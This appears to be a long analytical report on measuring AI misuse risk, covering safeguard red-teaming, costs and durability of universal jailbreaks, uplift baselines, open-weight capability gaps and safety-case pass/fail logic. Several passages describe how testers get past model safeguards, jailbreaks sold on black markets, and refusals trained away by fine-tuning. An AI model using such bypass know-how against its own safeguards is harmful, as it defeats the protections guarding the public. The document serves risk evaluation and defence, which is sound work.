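The study also tested the safeguards only lightly. The participants were paid to answer test questions, many of which a biology student might ask, and they used the researchers' own tool, so they did not risk losing accounts of their own. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra protections because of its abilities in biology. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human help on the most sensitive task, a long exercise in constructing a virus, two refused most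 or all of the prompts.

Even so, the study captures a novice's ability to ask another model when one refuses, which a test of one product would miss. For a novice with access to several models, the weakest safeguards therefore matter more than the strongest.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that refusals may protect less well than plausible wrong answers, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That may be true of determined users, but wrong answers would harm students and doctors who ask the same question for ordinary reasons and believe the answer.

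### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work out whether needing six hours of expert work to get past safeguards would be a serious obstacle or a trivial one. The hypothetical adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. The hypothetical developer already knows that its model could help such a person, so it has to show that safeguards bring the risk below a stated level.

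Experts write a set of requests that represent what the adversary would need to ask. A red team, paid large sums for success, then tries to get the model to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer). The developer records how many requests each tester has got the model to fulfil after each hour of work, which gives a curve relating effort to dangerous help.

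The developer measures account bans separately, because a real ban would interrupt the test. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the tester keeps access and the developer adds time to the tester's total. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

Next comes the estimate of harm:

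expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The developer calculates the expected harm with no model and with the safeguarded model, averaging over how long different adversaries are willing to keep trying. The difference is the uplift that remains after safeguards.

Safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

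Here r is the number of the adversary's requests that the model has answered, Q is the number of requests the adversary would make per day if the model never refused, and E(r) is the time the adversary spends getting past the safeguards to have r requests answered. p_before gives the chance of success after a given time with a helpful-only model, and p_after gives the chance with the safeguarded model. The equation means that an adversary with 40 answers is equally likely to succeed with either model, but takes longer to get those answers from the safeguarded one. Safeguards reduce harm when the delay is long enough that the adversary gives up.

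To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon, working eight hours a day. Each needs 40 answers and would ask two questions a day. Anyone who gets all 40 answers has a 5% chance of success, and six of the ten give up after 30 days. Without any AI model, the group would manage 0.1 successes a year.

| Safeguards | Days to get 40 answers | People who last that long | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
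|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Each answer takes three extra hours | 35 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, then keeps working | About 21 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same, but the provider closes the jailbreak every day and the next one takes another seven hours | About 38 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The institute's experts needed seven hours to jailbreak the stronger of the two models that Davies compared. In this example, a safeguard that takes seven hours to bypass gives almost no protection if the jailbreak keeps working, but good protection if the adversary has to spend seven hours on a new one every day. How quickly a provider finds and closes bypasses can therefore matter more than how long the first one takes.

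The result also depends on the six people giving up after 30 days. If they kept trying for 40, the safeguards in the second and fourth rows would prevent nothing. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist, so Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They list six assumptions behind it:

- Nobody causes the harm with less than two weeks' work.
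- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Adversaries ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- Adversaries ask a fixed number of questions a day and gain little from asking more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. That seems right for the daily number of questions, which the developer can set high. The argument is harder to apply to the two-week minimum, because no value makes the method suit an attack that takes an afternoon. The researchers leave such threats as an open problem. These threats probably include many cyberattacks, now that models can do much of the work themselves.

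The estimate depends just as much on the red team. If the testers are worse at jailbreaking than the people who eventually try, every later figure is too low. Clymer and colleagues want a team that is on average more competent than the novices, has at least the same resources, and owns no shares in the company. They also want testing to continue after release, including searches of social media and black markets for bypasses other people have found.

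### When one bypass reaches everyone

These results support two readings of how far a threat model can rely on safeguards. The hopeful reading is that the strongest safeguards already stop most novices. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and an amateur who experiments on a live product, unlike a paid tester, risks losing the account. Most people who want to do harm probably have neither the skill nor the patience to spend weeks on jailbreaks before starting on the weapon.

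Shared jailbreaks are a reason for less optimism about safeguards. Once a universal jailbreak is public, estimates that treat attempts as independent fail for every user at once. Even the best-defended products may be within a novice's budget. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below $14,000, which is less than half the budget Clymer and colleagues give their adversary. The actual cost could be much higher, but anyone selling a jailbreak could spread that cost over many buyers.

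Clymer and colleagues try to address this problem with a simulation in which novices begin attempts at random times. At some point a universal jailbreak appears that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Risk then rises quickly before settling at a higher level. With their example values, it still takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice may need months to complete an attempt. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

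This is the best available answer to the worry about shared bypasses, but it works only if the developer knows that the bypass exists, and a group that keeps it private may give no sign. Clymer and colleagues propose paying cash rewards for reported jailbreaks and buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures are good at finding bypasses that are for sale, but much less good at finding one that a careful group keeps secret.

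The simulation also assumes that news of a working jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. That is probably too optimistic, since a product that answers any question might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If attempts tripled, the threshold would be reached in less than three months, and the developer would have to act faster. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release so that the one-month figure is based on experience.

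The developer also has to be willing to restrict access. Withdrawing a model because of a forecast will be expensive for a company that has promised its customers a reliable service, especially if no one has yet misused the model. FAR.AI proposes a less demanding remedy for the weakest products. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that other developers already run in production, so a company whose safeguards can be broken for under $300 could adopt them without inventing anything. This minimum would raise the cost of getting past the safeguards on the hosted model that is cheapest to break, which is the one a novice with several accounts would end up using. It would do nothing about copies that people run on their own computers with the safeguards removed.

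## Which baseline each access condition calls for

An adversary blocked by one model's safeguards can still get help from other sources, and one who gets past them might have succeeded without that model. Uplift is the difference between what an adversary can do with the model and the baseline of what they could do without it, so an error in the baseline distorts the estimate as much as an error about the model.

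Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (November 2026) describes tests in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models try to break into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The OpenAI model would be a very large gain for an attacker with no model and little skill, but it would add about eight percentage points for one who had already downloaded DeepSeek.

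Even this small gap depends on the task and the budget. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek achieved 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker on a fixed budget could try many more times with DeepSeek.

### What each adversary would have otherwise

To choose a baseline, testers can ask what the adversary would use if this particular access disappeared.

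| Access condition | Example of an adversary | What they would have without that access |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | A novice with an ordinary account | A search engine, rival products and any open-weight model they can run or rent |
| Vetted access | A corrupt employee of an approved security firm | Their own skill, the public product and the best open-weight model for hacking |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | A customer who trains away refusals | An open-weight model that they could fine-tune themselves |
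| Insider | An engineer who runs a developer's hacking tests | The public product and the company's other internal tools |
| Stolen weights | A state group | Its own experts, and the best open-weight model after further training |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download a file | Open models already published, and closed products as far as their safeguards allow |

The novice has two reasonable baselines. Comparing the model with a search engine shows how much AI has changed what a novice can do. Comparing it with the best open-weight model shows how much this model would change that now. A developer that reports only the smaller difference can make a dangerous model look harmless, while reporting only the larger one can exaggerate what withholding the model would achieve.

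For the state group, a pass or fail result is not very informative because its experts may succeed without the model. Testers can instead measure the time or staff that the model saves, but this requires knowing how long the experts would have taken without it. In Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise, that baseline was the graders' estimate of 15 working days.

OpenAI defines its High threshold for AI self-improvement relative to a baseline of what its own researchers could do in 2024. If it instead compared each new model with researchers who already had the previous one, it might record a series of small improvements, none of which reached the threshold.

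### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

The High threshold in biology also uses a baseline with a fixed date. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline tools are things like search engines, textbooks and scientific databases.

OpenAI's rule for choosing which dangers to track also refers to 2021. One of the rule's five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not now cause it at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, but no frontier AI.

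Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps a new model from looking safe just because earlier chatbots, including OpenAI's own, already provided some of the help. Suppose a 2024 model taught novices half of what they needed and a 2026 model taught them the rest. Comparing the two models would miss the first half, but comparing the 2026 model with what was available in 2021 would count all of it.

A 2021 baseline has practical drawbacks. Testers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021, because researchers have since published more papers, videos and protocols. Testers can only block AI tools and accept that the other resources are slightly better than they were. Once all models beat the tools of 2021, the baseline also no longer shows how they compare with one another.

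OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify a baseline date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking. If an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether a new model that removes the same one should count.

### A laboratory trial against people without AI

The laboratory trial that CSIS reported used a baseline close to OpenAI's. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods.

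Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. This group could search, read textbooks, watch YouTube and read forums without posting. The researchers blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same internet access and could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Beforehand, everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

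The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

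Only the last difference was statistically significant. The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12%. Forecasts are a poor substitute for a comparison group. If the researchers had tested only the people with models and compared their 5.2% completion rate with the 12% forecast, they would have concluded that AI more than halved a novice's chances of finishing.

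Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a person with the models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as a rough guide.

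Other results suggest that the models helped people make progress. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This matters for a threat model because a real adversary doesn't have to stop after eight weeks.

The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The study added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when they were released. All of them ran without safety classifiers, but they were the companies' standard models, so their refusal training was probably still in effect. The participants' access was therefore somewhere between an ordinary account and a helpful-only model.

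The trial thus compares novices with access to mid-2025 models with the filters off to novices with no AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk, since participants had no special software built around the models and didn't always use them well. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, a weakness that newer or more specialised models may not share.

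The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may stop more novices than the tasks it tested do. In one way, the internet-only group was worse off than a real novice, who could have emailed an expert or asked a question on a forum. The trial also can't show what the commercial models add for someone who already has an open-weight one, because that would have needed a third group.

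### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

An internet-only comparison fits fewer novices each year because free models keep improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In October 2025, it found that leading open-weight models were about three months behind the best models. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months.

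Among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on Epoch's index, Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7 and Claude Opus 4 143.4. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published with open weights in January 2026, scored 148.2. By the time the researchers published their results in February, anyone could download a model with roughly the same general ability as the ones participants had when the trial began. This comparison is only rough, because the differences between the top scores are well within the margin of error and the index doesn't measure help in a laboratory.

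The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

How far GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models depended on the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, it matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

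Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a later estimate in October, using Epoch's separate hacking index. By then, the leading open model was GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General ability, from other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
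| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the table use different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening. None measures biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities. The gap could also change suddenly. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute doesn't claim to know when open models will match them.

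An open model that is several months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer measuring how much its model would help a hacker needs to include that ability in the baseline.

If the gap is four to seven months, a comparison with "the best open-weight model" is probably out of date within half a year. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and they published it six months later. A report should therefore name the open model it used and give the date. Developers can rerun automated tests on each major open release, but long trials with volunteers are too slow and expensive to repeat each time. For those trials, they could keep the AI-free group as a fixed reference and add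 a group that uses the best open model available at the start.

### Judging a release by what it adds

If a dangerous ability is already free to download, it's natural to ask what withholding another model would achieve. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure for an open release is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

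1. State the threat model.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models.
3. Work out which defences exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that researchers often disagreed because their studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one team might show that a model explains how to grow a virus without checking whether a textbook does too, while another might show that the textbook does but ignore the follow-up questions it can't answer.

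The best argument for this view is that withholding an eleventh model prevents little harm if ten equally capable ones are already available. Withholding it would also forgo the benefits for innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of power that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to open models. And a rule that ignored the other ten would penalise the latest developer for a danger that earlier developers created.

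The strongest reply is that risk can keep growing even if each release adds little. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2. If a developer may release any model that raises the novice's chance by less than 25% relative to the previous model, every model passes, yet after eight releases the chance is about 21%. Wallace and colleagues raised this worry about a series of open models, and it also applies to Anthropic's comparisons of each Claude model with the last.

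Kapoor and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. Its second step is to assess what the risk would be without open models, so a developer who follows it literally can't count last month's open release as part of the baseline. People who shorten the argument to "someone else has already released one as good" do count such releases. Even followed literally, though, the method allows comparisons with closed models, which also improve, so the baseline can still rise.

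A comparison with closed models also has to take safeguards into account. A closed model may be as capable as a new open one, but an adversary who gets only refusals from it can't use those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives two ways to show that a new model is safe by comparing it with an older one. The new model can be less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that was safe because of its safeguards, provided that it will have similar ones. An open-weight model can't meet that condition, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

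The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts the marginal-risk comparison but warns that making it at release "does not settle the question" of the harm that could follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1: better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak the model, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. The framework therefore proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model, and the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models.

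Developers can use a fixed baseline to decide how dangerous a model is and a moving one to decide how much withholding the model would help. OpenAI does something like this under its policy. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is High in biology. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

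### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework depends on a moving baseline. It lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise risk worldwide and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. This requirement constrains OpenAI when the rival sells access to a hosted model with weak filters. It constrains OpenAI little when the rival publishes weights, because almost any filter on a hosted product is more protective than safeguards that people can remove from their own copy.

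For open weights, OpenAI therefore has to rely mostly on its other main condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That again depends on the baseline. If OpenAI compares the change with a world that already contains the rival's model, it may find that lowering its own safeguards adds almost no risk. If it lowers them on this basis after each major open release, the total risk could grow as it did for the novice in the example.

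OpenAI could reduce this danger by lowering its safeguards only for help that the rival's model can already give. An open model several months behind might justify fewer refusals for ordinary hacking questions, but it would be a poor reason to relax protections on the stronger abilities of a model like Astra. Section 4.3 applies to a whole area, such as cybersecurity, so it doesn't make this distinction. It also has no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival withdraws its model or fixes its filters.

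## What a pass or a fail means under each access condition

Once testers have a baseline, they can set a limit on how much the model may add to it. A model passes if it stays under the limit and fails if it goes over. These terms are slightly confusing, because a model can pass a dangerous capability test either by doing badly at the task or by refusing to do it. Those are very different reasons to call a model safe, and a reader can't tell from the word "passed" which one applies.

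### Results without safeguards

If a helpful-only model passes after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, the developer can make an inability argument. A new jailbreak doesn't undo the pass, because it didn't depend on the model refusing.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show, beyond a low score, to argue that a model is incapable of causing a given harm. Testers work out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model, then choose tasks that the model would have to complete for any of those plans to work. The model must fail the tasks even after testers fine-tune it on them. The developer also needs evidence that fine-tuning usually brings out this kind of ability, that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse the model, and that the model will stay incapable while it is in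 use.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses hacking as its example. It sorts attackers into levels, such as a technical person with no security training and a cybersecurity apprentice, and measures how well each level does on practice challenges without the model. The model passes if it doesn't lift the untrained person to the apprentice's level. The paper proposes testing the easiest attacks first, on the grounds that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That seems right if the model carries out most of the attack. It is less certain if the user is an expert, who can correct the model's mistakes and may benefit from a model that a beginner couldn't steer.

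A pass could turn out to be wrong if, for example, a state trained the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers never had, or a developer under commercial pressure chose tasks that its model does badly at.

Failing a test without safeguards doesn't rule out a release, but the developer then needs safeguards and has to show that they work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and would later have to argue that nobody will use a dangerous ability to cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic has reached that point with known biological weapons, and OpenAI with hacking. The most consequential releases therefore now depend on tests of the product with its safeguards, where a pass is weaker evidence than a pass without them.

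### Results with safeguards on

A pass by the deployed model shows only that its safeguards held against that test. A developer needs further claims to conclude that the release is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument for a dangerous but restricted model that combines three claims: the restrictions stop the model from using its dangerous ability, nobody will modify the model to get around them, and nobody will steal the weights. A jailbreak test is evidence only for the first.

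The same paper also combines, in one example, refusal training with a claim that a system is harmless "regardless of how it is modified or used." These don't belong together, because anyone who can modify a model can usually train its refusals away.

A fail by the deployed model is more urgent, because people with ordinary accounts can already get dangerous help from it. Before calling it a fail, testers should check that the answers are correct, since a weak model may comply with every request and still add nothing to the danger.

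With vetted access, a fail may be what the developer intended. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of advanced hacking requests because OpenAI built it to, so the safety of that release depends on how well OpenAI screens and monitors the approved users.

The table applies this to the six access conditions. It assumes that the testers had the same access as the adversary, and that testers with the weights also tried training the model further.

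| Access condition | What a pass supports | What it doesn't support | What a fail requires | What would overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | The safeguards stop attackers like the testers | That the model lacks the ability, or that the developer could safely publish the weights | Better refusals and filters, or restricted access, before release | A new jailbreak, a model update or looser filters |
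| Vetted access | Even a corrupt approved user gains little | Anything about users who get a version with fewer refusals | Strict screening and monitoring, or a smaller group of users | Wider permissions |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | The provider's checks catch the kinds of training that testers tried | That other data or a stronger training option would fail too | Tighter checks, or no fine-tuning for untrusted customers | A new way to disguise data, or a more powerful service |
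| Insider with an unmitigated model | The model adds little for skilled staff who can only prompt it | That it adds little for novices, or for anyone who trains it further | Fewer people with access, better logs and approval by several people | Better tools, more computing power or a hidden ability |
| Stolen weights | A thief with the tested budget can't make the model dangerous enough | The same for a richer thief | Security strong enough to stop that thief | Better training data or cheaper computing |
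| Open weights | The model is safe to publish, if it passed by a good margin | That it will stay safe whatever people invent | Keep the weights private, or train a new model without the dangerous knowledge | Any later advance in training methods, data or tools |

How long a result has to hold also depends on the access condition. Clymer and colleagues (2024) tie a safety argument to a fixed period of use, which a developer could extend only after regulators reassessed the system. A provider can end that period by switching the model off. Use of published weights has no end date, so Goemans and colleagues want a more future-proof risk analysis before an open release.

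### Testing the same model both ways

Bowen and colleagues argued in March 2025 that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because each result affects how the other should be interpreted. They describe four combinations of ability and refusal, and they tested the approach on four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

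The evaluators had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions, which drew almost no refusals, as a substitute test of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 55% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, compared with 70 to 75% for GPT-4o and o1. On the 39 unsafe open-ended requests, GPT-4o complied with about 50%, and the other three models each complied with 10 to 15%.

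The table shows where each model falls if the highest acceptable score on the chemistry questions is 60% and if it is 80%.

| Combination | What the developer may do | Models at a 60% limit | Models at an 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little dangerous ability, refuses reliably | Sell access, and probably publish the weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
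| Little dangerous ability, often complies | Possibly release it, but improve the safeguards before building a stronger model | None | GPT-4o |
| Dangerous ability, refuses reliably | Sell restricted access, keep the weights secure, and add very reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning | o1 | None |
| Dangerous ability, often complies | Release nothing until the safeguards improve | GPT-4o | None |

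Moving the limit, with no new tests, changes the verdict on GPT-4o from "don't release it" to "release it and fix the refusals later". It also changes the verdict on o1 from needing its weights guarded to possibly being safe to publish. A limit of 50% would also have removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the models that might be safe as open weights. In their July summary, Bowen and colleagues say that the 60% limit and the accompanying 20% limit on compliance are arbitrary and only for illustration.

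Even with agreed limits, 39 requests are too few for fine distinctions between models. A model that complied with five of them (13%) could plausibly have a true compliance rate on similar requests of anywhere from about 6% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% limit. Only GPT-4o is clearly over the limit.

The stand-in held up fairly well in a smaller experiment on open models. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with full answers. As with the Safety Gap Toolkit, refusals fell sharply and multiple-choice scores barely moved. But for four of the five models, the share of open requests answered correctly didn't rise. The researchers treat that result cautiously because their automatic grader made visible mistakes. If the result is right, a model may be able to pick the correct answer out of four but not produce it without seeing the options, and a limit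 based on multiple-choice scores would be too strict.

Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates are useful even for a harmless model, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next one, and that ability scores are useful even for a well-guarded model, because they show how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. Some people would object that a developer needs only one good argument, since refusals don't matter if the model has no dangerous ability, and the ability doesn't matter if the refusals are reliable. The point about harmless models is good planning advice, but it half concedes this objection, since a convincing inability argument is enough for the release at hand. The point about well-guarded models is much stronger, since the developer can use ability scores to decide how reliable its safeguards need to be.

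### A worked example

In this invented example, 1,000 people try to cause some harm. Ten would succeed without the model, and 40 would succeed with unrestricted help from it. The developer's limit is double the number without the model, so more than 20 successes is a fail.

In a test without safeguards, all 1,000 people get unrestricted help, 40 succeed, and the model fails by a wide margin. If 5% of the people, or 50, get past the safeguards in a test of the product, then on average two of those 50 succeed, along with 9.5 of the other 950. The total is 11.5, so the product passes.

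In general, if a share *s* of the people get past the safeguards:

successes = 10 + 30 × *s*

The product therefore passes as long as no more than a third of the people get past the safeguards. If a bypass spreads after release and 600 of the 1,000 people have it, 24 of them succeed, as do 4 of the other 400. With 28 successes, the product fails even though the model has not changed.

| Situation | Successes per 1,000 people | Compared with the baseline | Verdict |
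|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | – | – |
| Unrestricted help for everyone | 40 | 4 times | Fail |
| Product, 5% get past the safeguards | 11.5 | 1.15 times | Pass |
| Product, 60% get past the safeguards | 28 | 2.8 times | Fail |
| Unrestricted help, when open models already let 3% succeed | 40 | 1.33 times | Pass |

Clymer and colleagues do this kind of calculation in their 2025 safety case, using time lost instead of shares of people. They suggest a useful way to interpret a pass by the product, in which the developer tries to show that its strong, guarded model is about as risky as a weaker model with no safeguards. Here, when 5% of people get through the safeguards, the product is about as risky as an unguarded model that raises everyone's chance from 1% to 1.15%. After the bypass spreads, it is as risky as an unguarded model that raises the chance to 2.8%.

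The example assumes that the 5% who get past the safeguards are no better than anyone else at causing the harm. In practice they may well be more capable. Suppose those 50 people would have a 5% chance of success without the model and a 20% chance with it, and the total without the model is still ten successes. Then the total with the product would be 17.5 instead of 11.5. Both tests would give the same results as before, but the product would be much closer to the limit. Testers could check whether the people who get past the safeguards are also the ones who do best on the task.

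In the last row of the table, open models already let 3% of people succeed, so 30 succeed before the release and unrestricted help raises that by only a third, to 40. A model with 40 successes passes easily here, though it failed badly in the second row. The result therefore has to be reported with its baseline. Against the original baseline of ten, the limit of 20 was already exceeded before the developer released anything.

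### Moving a result from one condition to another

Testing every model under all six conditions is expensive, so developers have good reason to reuse results. As a rule, a pass still applies to people with less access. Someone who holds the weights can do nearly anything a customer can do with the same model, so if testers with the weights couldn't make it dangerous, a customer probably can't either. A fail still applies to people with more access, because if an ordinary account is enough to get dangerous help, a copy of the weights is too. Neither result can be reused in the other direction, so a product's pass doesn't show that its weights are safe to publish, and a helpful-only model's fail doesn't show that the product is unsafe.

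The rule works only if everything else stays the same. A product may have web search or other tools that the tested variant lacked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists rate limits among the settings that testers can adjust under the EU's Code of Practice. A test under a strict limit may understate what a customer who pays for a higher limit can do.

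A pass carries over to a condition with less access only if the adversary is also the same. If expert staff gain nothing from a helpful-only model because they already know everything it can explain, the model passes the insider test. A novice might still learn a great deal from the same explanations, even with only an ordinary account.

If the limit is on total harm, the number of would-be attackers with access also matters. Suppose a model adds one in 1,000 to each would-be attacker's chance of success. On average, that adds 0.002 successes if there are two would-be attackers among the staff, and five if there are 5,000 among the customers.

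A pass on a helpful-only model does not rule out a fail under fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning can change what the model is able to do. Jailbreaks, approved accounts and helpful-only variants remove barriers to abilities the model already has. A customer who trains the ordinary product on good expert data could therefore end up with a more dangerous model than the helpful-only one. A pass through the fine-tuning service does not rule out a fail under insider access either, because the provider's filters may have blocked answers that an insider would see. Testers need both results, or a single worst-case test with the refusals removed, the extra training added and the filters off.

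OpenAI's 2025 framework is mostly consistent with this. If OpenAI turns on fine-tuning for an existing model or publishes its weights, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, it has to assess the model again. A footnote sets a looser rule for cases where OpenAI itself fine-tunes, compresses or distils a model that was below High. The resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. That assumption is sensible when OpenAI is making a cheaper or more polite version of its own model, but developers shouldn't extend it to customers who choose the training data.

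A result for one model can also apply to others. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes how the Code lets a developer concentrate on its most capable model. For example, if a developer trains the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them. This is reasonable for an inability argument, since a smaller model from the same family is unlikely to know more about weapons than the large one.

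Assuming that a pass on Opus also covers Sonnet and Haiku is riskier when the safety argument rests on safeguards than when it rests on a lack of capability. Similar safeguards may not work equally well on every model, and Davies found that general ability explains very little of how well models resist jailbreaks. Testers could check this with little effort by taking the jailbreaks that came closest to working on Opus and trying them on Sonnet and Haiku.

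## How evaluation reports limit their conclusions to the access tested

Readers can't tell whether a result applies under other access conditions unless the report describes the conditions of the test. The UK AI Security Institute described them at unusual length in December 2026, when it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure.

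### The Zero Energy test

The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a set of computers on which people or models can practise attacks. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the computers sign or encrypt internal traffic, and software on them blocks attacks automatically.

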